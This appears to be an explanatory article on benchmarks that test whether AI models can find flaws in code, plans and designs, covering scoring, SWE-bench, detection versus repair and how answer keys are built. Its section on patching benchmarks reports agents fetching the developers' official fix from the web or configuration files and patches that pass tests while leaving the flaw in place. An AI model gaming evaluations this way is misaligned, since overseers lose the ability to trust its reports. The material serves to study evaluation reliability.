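# Benchmarks for whether AI models can find flaws in code, designs and plans

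## What does it mean to test whether a model can find flaws?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI models. In most programming benchmarks, the model produces something, such as a new function or a repair. SWE-bench, a well-known example, scores repairs by running tests on them. In a flaw-finding benchmark, the model is given finished work, such as a change to a program, a plan for a delivery round or a design for a database, and has to say what is wrong with it, or that nothing is.

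A flaw here is a property of a piece of work that makes it fail its purpose or its specification. Programmers call flaws in code bugs or defects. A critique is a statement that names a flaw and explains why it is one. For example, "Line 40 divides by the number of past orders, which is zero for a new customer" is a critique, but "This function is messy" and "line 40 looks suspicious" are not.

### What a reviewer receives and returns

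Software teams have long looked for flaws by hand, through code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine. An author submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase that others review before it goes into the main version. One or more reviewers comment on particular lines, the author answers or revises, and the reviewers eventually accept or reject the pull request. They mostly look at the diff, meaning the lines that the change adds and removes, usually with a few unchanged lines around them for context.

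Catching defects is only one reason to review code. Newman and colleagues also list spreading knowledge through a team and creating a sense of shared ownership of the code, and a flaw-finding benchmark does not measure either of these.

The practice used to be much heavier. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace it back to Michael Fagan's inspections of 1976, which were formal meetings with assigned roles and checklists. Fagan reported that inspections could catch most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80% of them. Lawrence Votta later found that participants spotted most of the defects while preparing alone, before the meeting started. That helped to clear the way for today's lighter reviews, in which people read and comment whenever it suits them. (It is also mildly reassuring for anyone who builds a benchmark in which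 a single reviewer sits alone with the material.)

According to Kamalı and colleagues, code reviewers often lack the reasons behind a change and a picture of how the surrounding program behaves, and getting that context is their main difficulty. A human reviewer can ask the change's author, but a model has only what the benchmark's builders give it, which may be the bare diff, the diff with the author's description, or the whole codebase. When they provide the whole codebase, the builders typically test a review agent, which is a language model with tools (for searching files or running code, say) that inspects a change and writes review comments. A claim that a model "finds half the bugs" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the model was given.

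Reviewing plans and designs follows the same pattern. The reviewer of a plan receives a goal, a starting situation, some rules and a sequence of steps, and identifies the step that breaks a rule (the van delivers a parcel that nobody loaded) or points out that the steps never reach the goal. The reviewer of a design receives the requirements and a description of something not yet built, and returns comments like "the only backup sits on the same server as the original". Reviewers' comments on a design have less to be checked against, because there is nothing to run.

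In practice, code review and design review overlap. When Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. One developer they interviewed described a team that now puts the design document and the code in a single pull request.

### From a verdict to a ranked list

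A small invented example makes it easier to see what a benchmark can demand. A company runs a program every night that emails customers on the last day of their subscription. A pull request arrives with the description "Send each customer one reminder, when seven days or fewer remain". Its diff replaces one line:

```diff
  for c in customers:
-     if c.days_left == 0:
+     if c.days_left < 7:
          send_reminder(c)
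```

The change has three flaws that are easy to miss at a glance, and a test with one customer who has three days left would still pass. A customer with exactly seven days left gets no reminder that night, because the code checks for "less than seven". Nothing records who has already had a reminder, so the same people get the email every night. In this company's system, `days_left` drops below zero once a subscription has run out, so the code will also tell people who left years ago that their subscription is about to end.

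The least a test can require is a verdict on whether a change is correct or flawed. Verdicts are easy to score because a program can check a one-word answer, but they don't show whether the model knows what the flaw is. A model that answers "flawed" only because of the variable name `c` gets full marks even if the real flaw is something else. A model that answers "flawed" to everything would also get full marks if every item were flawed, so the test needs correct items too, and a count of false rejections (correct items that the reviewer calls flawed).

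Asking for a location, such as a file and line or a step in a plan, makes lucky guesses less likely, because a reviewer will rarely pick the right line of a two-thousand-line change by chance. A program can still do the scoring. In the reminder example, however, all three flaws trace back to the same line, so a reviewer who points there may have seen all of them, or one, or none. Omissions are also a problem because they have no location of their own. One reviewer might reasonably assign the missing record of sent reminders to the condition, another to the call that sends the email, and a third to a database table that the diff doesn't change.

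Requiring an explanation closes most of that gap, because the reviewer has to write an actual critique, such as "customers will get this email every night until they renew". That is hard to produce by luck, and the author needs it to fix the problem. Scoring then takes some reading, since the same point can be worded in many ways. Requiring an explanation also doesn't test thoroughness. If the benchmark asks for one flaw per item, a reviewer can get full credit for explaining the seven-day slip without mentioning that former customers still get the emails.

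The most demanding task is to list all the flaws, worst first. This is the closest to what a working reviewer does, and it tests whether the reviewer finds everything, avoids reporting non-problems and can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. The order matters because people stop reading before the end. Kamalı and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with AI help raised more low-severity issues but no additional high-severity ones, which would have looked like progress if only the number of findings had been counted. A ranked list still doesn't show whether the reviewer could fix any of the flaws, or whether a real author would act on the comments.

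### Scoring a list

To score a list, the builders need an answer key, which some call a golden set. It contains the flaws that the benchmark treats as true for an item. The key for the reminder email has three entries. The builders also need a way to decide which comments match which entries. Comparing the text isn't enough, because a comment and an entry can describe the same flaw without sharing a word, as "People will get spammed until they renew" and "no record of sent reminders" do. Builders therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a comment matches an entry in the key, or whether it is valid at all.

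Suppose that a reviewer makes five comments on the change, in this order:

1. Customers with exactly seven days left get no email.
2. The variable `c` should have a clearer name.
3. The call to `send_reminder` needs error handling (which that function already contains).
4. Customers will get the email again every night.
5. The value `days_left` might be text rather than a number (it never is).

The comments about the seven-day slip and the nightly repeats match entries in the key. The others match nothing, and nobody has mentioned the former customers. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are correct, recall is the share of the flaws in the key that the reviewer finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

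- precision = 2 / 5 = 0.40
- recall = 2 / 3 ≈ 0.67
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.50

F1 uses the harmonic mean because the ordinary average can hide very low precision. A reviewer who writes a hundred comments and thereby finds all three flaws has a precision of 0.03 and a recall of 1.0. The ordinary average of the two is about 0.52, almost the same as the 0.53 of the reviewer above. F1 is 0.06, which better reflects how unhelpful the author would find the review.

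F1 can also give very different reviewers the same score. A reviewer who makes only one comment, about the nightly repeats, has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.33, which gives an F1 of 0.50, the same as for the reviewer with five comments. Which reviewer a team would prefer depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and how much time the team has to read comments, but F1 weights precision and recall equally.

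These numbers do not depend on the order of the comments. Recall@k does, because it counts only the reviewer's k highest-ranked findings. If the list above is in ranked order, recall@3 is 1/3, because the seven-day slip is the only flaw from the key in the top three. When the item is correct and the key is empty, recall is undefined because it would require dividing by zero, so correct items need a separate measure.

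Precision matters to the people who have to read a model's output, as Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) shows. Engineers at the company, which runs internet infrastructure, first tried several existing AI review tools. Many worked well but were not flexible enough for a firm of that size. The engineers then put a diff into a rough prompt and told a language model to find bugs. They got a flood of vague suggestions, syntax errors that did not exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Much of the system they went on to build exists to keep bad comments from reaching people. It has up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinating agent, which removes duplicates, judges how severe each finding is and posts one combined comment.

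### Why the question matters now

Models now write a large share of new code. Inc. Russia reports that in a survey of 705 developers by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, the share who use AI for at least half of their code rose from 12% to 42% within a year. People or tools have to check all of this code, and checking has not sped up to match.

The broadest evidence for this comes from the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who compared firms before and after they adopted coding agents, using records from more than 700 firms between 2021 and March 2026 (Infobae, *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes*, 2026). After adoption, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which firms completed features showed no statistically significant change. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections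 nearly doubled. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Demirer, Musolff and Yang similarly estimate in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) that AI effort is a poor substitute for human effort in releasing software, so slow human steps cancel most of the gains from faster ones.

An obvious response is to have models review code too, and many firms are trying it. In November 2026 LeadDev, a publication for software engineers and their managers, released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*, reports that 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck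 in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from a finding that review is the bottleneck. In the same survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that nearly half have stopped checking the code themselves.

Other data give context for the 47%. By March 2026, 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's sample used some form of AI review, but AI agents wrote only 23% of the review comments. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub that had received at least one AI review, but describes the practice as growing but still a minority phenomenon. Public projects on GitHub may differ from the companies in LeadDev's survey.

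AI review has not clearly relieved the pressure on reviewers so far. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of 2,590 respondents had used AI for review. Of those who compared their situation with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. People who used AI for review had, if anything, slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suspect that this is because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, not because AI overloads them, which seems right. Of the same respondents, 78% thought that AI had made their reviews better, but this is a self-report, and reviewers can't account for missed bugs they never learn about.

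Human reviewers also change as they review more agent-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests. As reviewers gained experience with such code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line commenting fell by 22%. Better agents don't seem to explain the rise, because it tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. The paper also rules out easier pull requests because their median size stayed flat, but this evidence is weaker, since a short change can be easy or hard.

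These tests also matter for human oversight of AI systems. Kamalı and colleagues already call code review the "primary control surface" for the quality and accountability of AI-produced code. As models produce longer and more complex work, overseers may have to rely on a model's critiques of code, plans and designs that they cannot check alone. They would then need to know how often those critiques miss real flaws or report false ones.

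## How does finding a flaw differ from fixing one?

Fixing a bug involves finding it somehow, so a benchmark that scores fixes also tests finding, but only in part. The solver starts with information that a reviewer doesn't have, and a model can sometimes submit a passing fix without having worked out what was wrong.

### A SWE-bench task from start to finish

SWE-bench uses reports of problems in popular open-source Python projects, along with the pull requests that resolved them. In each task, the model receives the text of one report, which GitHub calls an issue, and a copy of the project's code from just before the developers' fix. The model usually works as an agent that can search and edit the files and run code. It then submits a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

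A scoring program applies the patch and runs tests from the project, without anyone reading the patch. The developers wrote some of these tests along with their own fix, and the model never sees them. These hidden tests failed on the old code and must now pass. Other tests passed on the old code and must still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

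Suppose the subscription-reminder program described earlier had gone live, and customer support had filed an issue titled "Customers get the same email every night". A hidden test might run the program on two consecutive nights and count the emails. A solver who adds a record of sent reminders will pass even though the program's other two flaws remain, because neither the issue nor the test covers them.

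The solver knows from the issue that a flaw exists, so a solver who sees nothing wrong in the code must have missed something. When a reviewer sees nothing wrong, the code may be correct. The issue also describes a symptom, such as "the same email every night", which points the solver to the code that chooses the recipients. The symptom suggests an experiment, running the program twice, that can confirm the cause and later the repair. The solver also knows to stop once the symptom is gone. A reviewer who has found one flaw doesn't know whether more remain, and every further comment may be wrong.

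SWE-bench is meant to measure repair, but its bugs can also be used to test whether a model can find flaws. CR-Bench does this by turning SWE-bench items into review tasks.

### What the hints are worth

Research on hardware gives a rough idea of how much it helps to know where a bug is. *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair* (2026) cites an earlier system, LiK, which repairs code in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. LiK's first-attempt success rate rose from 40.39% to 58.92% when it was given accurate information about the bug's location.

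*What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026) found a wider gap between bugs that a tool reports and bugs that it doesn't. Its benchmark, RTLRepairBench, has 374 cases with errors that a checking tool flags, such as a missing semicolon, and 85 in which the code passes that check but the circuit does the wrong thing. Six models that repaired between 87.7% and 100% of the first kind repaired only 10.6% to 75.3% of the second. Some of that difference probably reflects how hard the bugs are to fix rather than to find, since a missing semicolon is also very easy to fix.

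A cleaner comparison would keep the bugs the same and change only what the model knows about them. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, a December 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, makes this comparison for logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule, called an invariant, about how it should work. For example, a compression program has a logic bug if it unpacks a file into something slightly different from the original, even if it never crashes or shows an error message. Automatic bug-hunting tools mostly look for crashes and similar failures, so they tend to miss logic bugs.

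The test used 21 known bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. Nine came from the database engine SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The model received the source code from before each fix and had to submit inputs that triggered the bug. A program then ran each input on the old and fixed versions. If the two gave different outputs or return values, the model had rediscovered the bug.

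This scoring method needs no LLM judge or matching of comments to an answer key, but it relies on the assumption that a successful input is a sign the model reasoned correctly about the broken rule. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and received no information about its score until the run ended. Each method got three runs per bug and needed only one of them to succeed.

In the blind trials, the model had to infer the rule from the code. In the informed trials, the researchers told it the rule. They tried four methods with the model Claude Mythos 5:

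| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review (the model reads the code and tests its suspicions) | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs (the model tries to argue that the code obeys its rules) | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help (a tool runs the program on masses of generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with a model's help (an engine works out which inputs lead down which path) | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of which the engine confirmed |

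Once the model knew the rule, it could nearly always find a way to break it. The hard part was guessing the rule, which fits the researchers' description of the remaining challenge as "forming the hypothesis given only the source code". A bug report often supplies the rule. For example, "Customers get the same email every night" implies that they should get it only once. A reviewer who has only the code has to come up with that expectation alone.

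The researchers also ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models might do better only because they have read about the bugs in their training data, so the researchers asked each model about all 21 without showing it the code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it claimed about as often to remember bugs that the researchers had made up. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs published up to 2024 and at most one of the 11 published afterwards.

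There were nine bugs that no model recognised. Sonnet 4.5 found none of these, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so the improvement doesn't come from memory alone. Mythos 5.2 did much better on the other twelve, finding ten, and memory may well have helped there. But Opus 4.5, which recognised none of the bugs, also did better on those twelve, finding four, so they may simply be easier. It is hard to say more with so few bugs.

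The models also found 316 distinct bugs outside the set of 21, all in old versions of the projects. An LLM judge verified them and removed duplicates. The maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. None of them improved a model's score, because an input counts only if the fixed version behaves differently, and the fix for one bug usually leaves the others in place. A solver working from a bug report would have had no reason to look for them.

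In separate work on current software, the same code-review method found a flaw in macOS that could give a local user full control of the machine, and another in the firmware updates of Caliptra, a security component for chips. Correctness proofs revealed more than 100 bugs in a part of Linux that checks whether programs can safely run in the system's core. These results are good evidence that recent models can find logic bugs unaided, but they don't show how much of a reader's time the models would waste in the process. All 21 benchmark items contained a bug, and a model could get full credit by submitting 999 useless inputs and one good one, so the score resembles recall and doesn't measure precision.

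### Detection and repair on the same targets

Two security projects from 2025 tested both detection and repair, and they appear to disagree about which is harder. BountyBench, by Zhang and colleagues, uses 40 real vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) for which organisations had paid the people who reported them. It tests whether an agent can detect a vulnerability in a system, and whether it can exploit or patch one it already knows about. The models tested are now old, but one agent's scores differed widely between detection and patching. With up to three attempts, OpenAI's Codex CLI agent, running the model o3, detected 12.5% and patched 90%. A different agent had the best score on the exploit task, 67.5%.

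In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found more flaws than they patched. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems searched open-source software for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. Together, the systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities and produced 11 patches for them.

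The disagreement mostly disappears once one asks what the patching agent already knew. BountyBench hands the agent the vulnerability, so its patch score leaves out the difficulty of detection. In DARPA's final, nobody handed over anything, and a system normally had to find a flaw before it could repair it. For flaws that a system has to find first, the arithmetic is:

share patched = share found × share patched among those found

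The share patched can't exceed the share found, however easy the patching is. The teams patched 43 of the 54 planted vulnerabilities they found, or about 80%, not far from BountyBench's 90%. In both cases, agents repaired most of the flaws they knew about.

The detection results differ more because the systems and flaws were different. The DARPA count pools the results of seven teams, each of which had built a system around its models that included conventional bug-hunting tools. A system could prove it had found a flaw with an input that crashed the program or set off an automatic detector, and conventional tools are good at producing such inputs. BountyBench's detection score is for one general-purpose agent tested on a broader mix of flaws, many of which don't cause crashes.

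### What a passing fix leaves open

The comparison so far depends on the assumption that an agent that repairs a flaw has understood it. Zhu and Ranawat tested this with 274 pieces of model-written RTL code that compiled but failed their tests. They asked six models for a working version under three conditions: with only the broken code, with the broken code and the specification, which describes what the circuit should do, and with only the specification. In the last condition, the models had no flaw to find and could only write the circuit from scratch.

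| Model | Broken code only | Broken code and specification | Specification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.3% | 81.5% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 71.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.6% | 51.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.3% | 46.5% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.0% | 39.1% | 41.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 51.6% | 70.0% |

Three of the six models did better without the broken code than with it, Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 18 percentage points. For most of the six, a conventional repair score would be much the same whether or not the model had seen the broken code. Zhu and Ranawat avoid claiming that the models ignored the code, because similar averages don't show how a model arrived at any one answer. In most cases they also took only one answer per model and condition, and the 274 failures come from only 112 design tasks, so the smaller differences may be noise.

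Rewriting code without finding the flaw should be less useful in a SWE-bench task, because a model can't rewrite a project of many thousands of lines from a short issue. It can still rewrite one function from its documentation, and the tests wouldn't show whether it had found the flaw.

Tests can also fail a good repair. When Zhu and Ranawat used simulation to score repairs of 79 of the behavioural bugs, giving GPT-5.5 the specification seemed to lower its success rate from 75.9% to 64.6%. When they left out the first clock cycle, in which a circuit may not yet have settled into a defined state, the specification seemed to raise the rate from 91.1% to 98.7%. A formal equivalence check agreed with the second result. *REFORGE* (2026), which describes a repair system for RTL code, calls for separate evidence of defect removal, preservation of other behaviour, and security, because passing a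 test doesn't establish any of them.

In ordinary software, the usual problem is a patch that removes the symptom but not the flaw. Many benchmarks for security patches use a proof of concept, an input that triggers the bug, and count a patch as successful if the input no longer crashes the program. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 security-related bugs from 84 open-source projects. They ran this check, then the project's existing tests, and then the tests that the developers had added with their own fix.

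Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' stricter tests in only 60.7%, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.0, the figures were 77.7% and 43.8%. The existing tests did little to distinguish the patches that failed from those that passed, since every model passed the existing tests about 95% of the time or more.

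One of the bugs was in `range()`, a PHP function that builds a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because a faulty check could treat an argument as text when it wasn't. The developers corrected the check. A more defensive patch leaves the check alone and raises an error just before the crash if either argument isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests. But the defensive patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which should work because PHP converts the text `'0'` into a number. Whoever wrote that patch would have known where the program crashed but not what the function was meant to accept. Anthropic's model lacked this second kind of knowledge in the blind trials.

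Better information about the symptom can widen the gap between stopping a crash and passing the developers' tests. For the 62 bugs in the programming language Go, Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 a short, readable program that triggered the bug. The share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, while the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Failing those tests doesn't prove that an agent misunderstood the flaw. The tests check for the behaviour one team intended, and an agent could understand the flaw but choose a different behaviour that the bug report didn't rule out.

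In some runs the agents didn't need to diagnose anything. One with web access fetched the developers' fix within its first four actions after reading the bug report, and later cited the page. Another found an earlier, related fix in the project's history and copied it almost line for line, though Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would have looked there too. A third read a configuration file that led to the official patch. The scoring program also rejected correct work. One agent wrote a correct fix and its own test, but was marked as failing because the test clashed with the developers' version of the same file. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reports that the team reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets, and that each of the five for AI agents was open to at least one such problem.

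High scores on older sets of public bugs need similar caution. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of the 300 repair tasks in SEC-bench, a benchmark of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Some of those patches may be memorised copies of the developers' fixes, and others may only suppress the one crash that the benchmark checks for.

People have audited SWE-bench in a similar way. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four developers to review 296 AI-written patches for the three SWE-bench projects they maintain. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the developers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed human-written patches that had already been merged into the projects, without knowing whether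 a person or a model had written each patch, and approved only 68% of the human-written ones. METR adjusted its results for this strictness, but the share of AI-written patches that the developers would accept was still about 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench score on average.

Some patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which can happen even when a model has diagnosed the bug correctly. But METR describes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections as basic functional errors, where the patch passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. For a current agent working with a reviewer, the gap is probably smaller than 24 points. Stronger models have since replaced the five in the study, and those five had one attempt each, while a human author can normally revise a patch after feedback.

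### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A benchmark can avoid this problem by forbidding the fix. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reuses many of Zhu and Ranawat's failures, but gives the model the specification and one piece of code and tells it to judge the code, not repair it. A new version of the circuit gets no credit. The model may still work out its own version and compare the two, but that is a legitimate way to find a flaw.

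A correct verdict can still rest on a wrong reason, however, and researchers noticed early on that recognising a bad answer and explaining what is bad about it are separate skills. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared them with each other and with the skill of writing a good answer in the first place. To put all three on one scale, they measured each by the quality of the answers that it leads to:

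- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- Discrimination (D) is the quality of the answer that comes out on top when the model writes N answers and then rates them itself.
- Critique (C) is the quality of the answer that comes out on top when the model writes N answers and a critique of each, and the answer with the least severe critique wins. A human checks that the critiques are valid.

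If D is higher than G, the model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. If D is higher than C, the model can tell that some answers are worse but can't say why. The difference D − C is the critique-discrimination gap. It matters for oversight because a person who relies on the model's critiques won't learn about flaws that the model detects but can't explain.

The measurements suggested that even large models of the time had relevant knowledge that they could not, or did not, put into critiques. On three simpler tasks (addition, sorting words alphabetically and answering questions about a text), the gap was negative, so choosing by critique worked better than choosing by the model's own ratings. Saunders and colleagues attributed the negative gap partly to an unfair comparison, because a human threw out invalid critiques in C, while D relied on the model's imperfect judgement.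 They therefore also defined a version of C without the human, in which a second model predicts how helpful a person would find each critique, and an answer counts as poor if its critique scores high.

Those models predate ChatGPT, and more recent evidence looks better, at least for short pieces of code. Mahmud audited all 1,309 cases in which one of 12 models had correctly called a faulty circuit buggy. Two LLM judges compared each explanation with the real defect, a third settled their disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the judges had labelled false. In 94% of cases, the explanation named the real defect. When the strongest models correctly called a circuit buggy, they almost always gave the right reason, but the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the faulty circuits buggy and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The 2022 experiment used explanations to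 choose between answers, whereas Mahmud counted the correct explanations directly. The audit also covers only flaws that the models had flagged, so it can't show whether they noticed others without reporting them.

Mahmud also saw the reverse of the 2022 problem, with explanations that were better than the verdicts. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. One model called a circuit correct, then accurately explained that the circuit computed the wrong function. When Mahmud had the models reason before giving a verdict, they got all 15 right.

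## Where does the list of true flaws come from?

Checking an explanation against the real defect, as Mahmud did, requires knowing what the defect is. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in any large program, so benchmark builders have to assemble an answer key from partial evidence. They can collect the comments that human reviewers left on a change, trace later bug fixes back to the changes that made them necessary, or deliberately add flaws to working code. Each method introduces its own kind of error into the key, and these errors can be large enough to change how good a model looks.

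### Comments from human reviewers

GitHub keeps reviewers' comments on each pull request. A benchmark builder can restore a project to its state before the review, show the change to a model and check whether the model raises the same points as the reviewers.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from pull requests in the 12 Python projects that SWE-bench draws on. After Zeng and colleagues removed those that had no review comments or were very large, 21,350 remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the discussion and history of each one three times, each time listing the changes that reviewers had asked for, and Zeng and colleagues kept a pull request only if the three lists agreed. Pull requests with at least one requested change became candidates for the flawed half of the benchmark, and those with none became candidates for the clean half.

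The team sampled clean pull requests to match the flawed ones in size, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by length without understanding the code. Five graduate students then checked 2,000 candidates, with two students on each. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect), was 0.66, so even people who could read the whole discussion sometimes disagreed about what the reviewers had wanted. The finished benchmark has 500 flawed pull requests, with an average of 1.9 entries each in the key, and 500 clean ones.

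Some of the requested changes don't point to real flaws. In the raw data, fewer than 15% of the requested changes affected what the program does. The rest were about things like comments, names, layout and code organisation. The students removed pull requests in which reviewers had asked only for changes to documentation or formatting, which raised the share of functional changes to 31.8%. More than two thirds of the answer key is therefore still about something other than the program's behaviour, and much of that is a matter of preference. Zeng and colleagues point out that one reviewer may ask for a different implementation where another would have accepted the first.

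This affects how to interpret the low scores. In the main comparison, the best combination was Gemini 2.5 Pro with PR-Review, a tool built around a carefully written prompt, which found 23% of the entries in the key with a precision of 17%, for an F1 of 0.19. GPT-5 with the same tool found 36% of all entries but 65% of the functional ones, so much of its low recall comes from missing entries that reflect the reviewers' preferences. Precision also depends on the share of clean pull requests, because every comment on one counts as a false positive. On the flawed half alone, the Gemini combination's precision was between 30% and 44%, depending on how many entries the pull request had.

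Its recall fell from 38% on pull requests with one entry to 9% on those with five or more, which suggests that it stopped after reporting a couple of points. Different runs also found different flaws. When Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro merge five of its own reviews into one, F1 rose to 0.24. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

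*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses reviewers' comments more directly, taking them as the list of true flaws without rewriting them. The benchmark has 350 merged pull requests from 65 projects, mostly in Python, and each pull request has at least two substantive comments by people. Kumar excluded pull requests in which more than 30% of the comments seemed to come from AI reviewers, since a model would otherwise get credit for agreeing with another model.

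Eight models reviewed a sample of 100 pull requests at three levels of context:

- the diff with a short summary of the changes, in about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one)
- the same, plus information about the surrounding code and how it runs, in about 2,200 tokens
- all of that, plus an outline of the tests, in about 2,500 tokens

With only the diff and summary, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. On a composite score that rewards recall and precision and penalises made-up claims, all eight models scored lower with the most context than with the least, and the biggest drop came when the surrounding code was added. Kumar attributes this to models losing track of the changed lines once other code sits next to them.

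That may be right, but 2,500 tokens is very little. The average pull request in the benchmark adds 218 lines across nine files, which probably doesn't fit, and Kumar's software leaves out any file it can't include whole. A model may therefore lose marks for missing flaws in code it never saw. The experiment also can't show how an agent would do if it could search the whole codebase. Kumar's results by difficulty call for some caution too, because he gives two different breakdowns of the dataset. In one, 34% of the pull requests have an issue visible in the changed lines, and in the other, 66% do.

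Both benchmarks treat reviewers' comments as the list of true flaws, but reviewers comment for many reasons and miss things. Suppose the reviewer of the subscription-reminder change left two comments before approving it, one asking for a clearer name than `c` and one pointing out the seven-day slip. The key then has two entries, one of which is a nitpick. It omits the nightly repeats and the emails to former customers because the reviewer didn't notice them. A model that reports all three real flaws and ignores the name has reviewed the change perfectly, but it gets a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.50.

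Kumar partly allows for this by labelling comments "plausible", rather than made up, when they are factually correct but match nothing a person wrote. Other builders pool confirmed findings from several reviewers into the key. Zeng and colleagues sorted 100 of the functional false positives by cause, such as a misunderstanding of the surrounding code. None of the causes they named was a real flaw that the reviewers had overlooked, either because there were hardly any such flaws or because nobody was looking for them.

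### Later fixes traced back to their cause

A bug that someone had to fix months later is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, and the original reviewers may well have missed it. But the fix alone doesn't identify the pull request that introduced the bug, which a review benchmark needs.

The usual way to find it is SZZ, a method that takes its name from the initials of its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*. It is the most widely used method of its kind, and Lenarduzzi, Palomba and colleagues (2020) put the number of research papers that have applied it at more than 200. With today's tools, the procedure goes roughly like this:

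1. Find a commit (a saved set of changes) that fixes a reported bug, for example because its message contains the bug's number.
2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. Run `git blame` on the version just before the fix, which gives the last commit to touch each of those lines.
4. Set aside commits made after someone reported the bug, since they normally can't have caused it.
5. Find the pull request that brought in the remaining commit.

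The builder then shows the model that pull request and adds the bug to the answer key. Only this last step is specific to review benchmarks.

Śliwerski and colleagues illustrate the earlier steps with a fix that changes lines 20 and 40 of a file and deletes line 60. Developers had last changed those lines in February, May and June 2003. A user had reported the bug in April, which rules out the May and June changes and leaves the February commit as the identified cause. That appears correct, because line 20 divides a number by zero.

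Things go wrong when somebody tidies the code between the mistake and the fix. Say the seven-day slip in the reminder program has this history:

```
March  PR 101   if c.days_left < 7:         introduces the flaw
May    PR 140   if c.days_remaining < 7:    renames the variable
June   PR 163   if c.days_remaining <= 7:   fixes the flaw
```

Suppose PR 101 introduces a bug, PR 140 later renames a variable on the same line, and a customer reports the bug in June. The fix changes that line, and `git blame` shows PR 140 as the last change to it. The date check doesn't rule out PR 140, because the rename came before the complaint. The answer key therefore lists a bug in PR 140, and a reviewer who correctly approves the rename is marked as missing a flaw. PR 101 might even be listed as clean, in which case a reviewer who finds the real bug is marked as raising a false positive.

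The basic method also can't identify a faulty commit when a fix only adds lines. To stop the nightly repeats, a developer might add a check for earlier reminders without changing any existing lines, which leaves nothing to run `git blame` on. In other cases no commit is at fault, for example when code worked until an outside service changed its behaviour.

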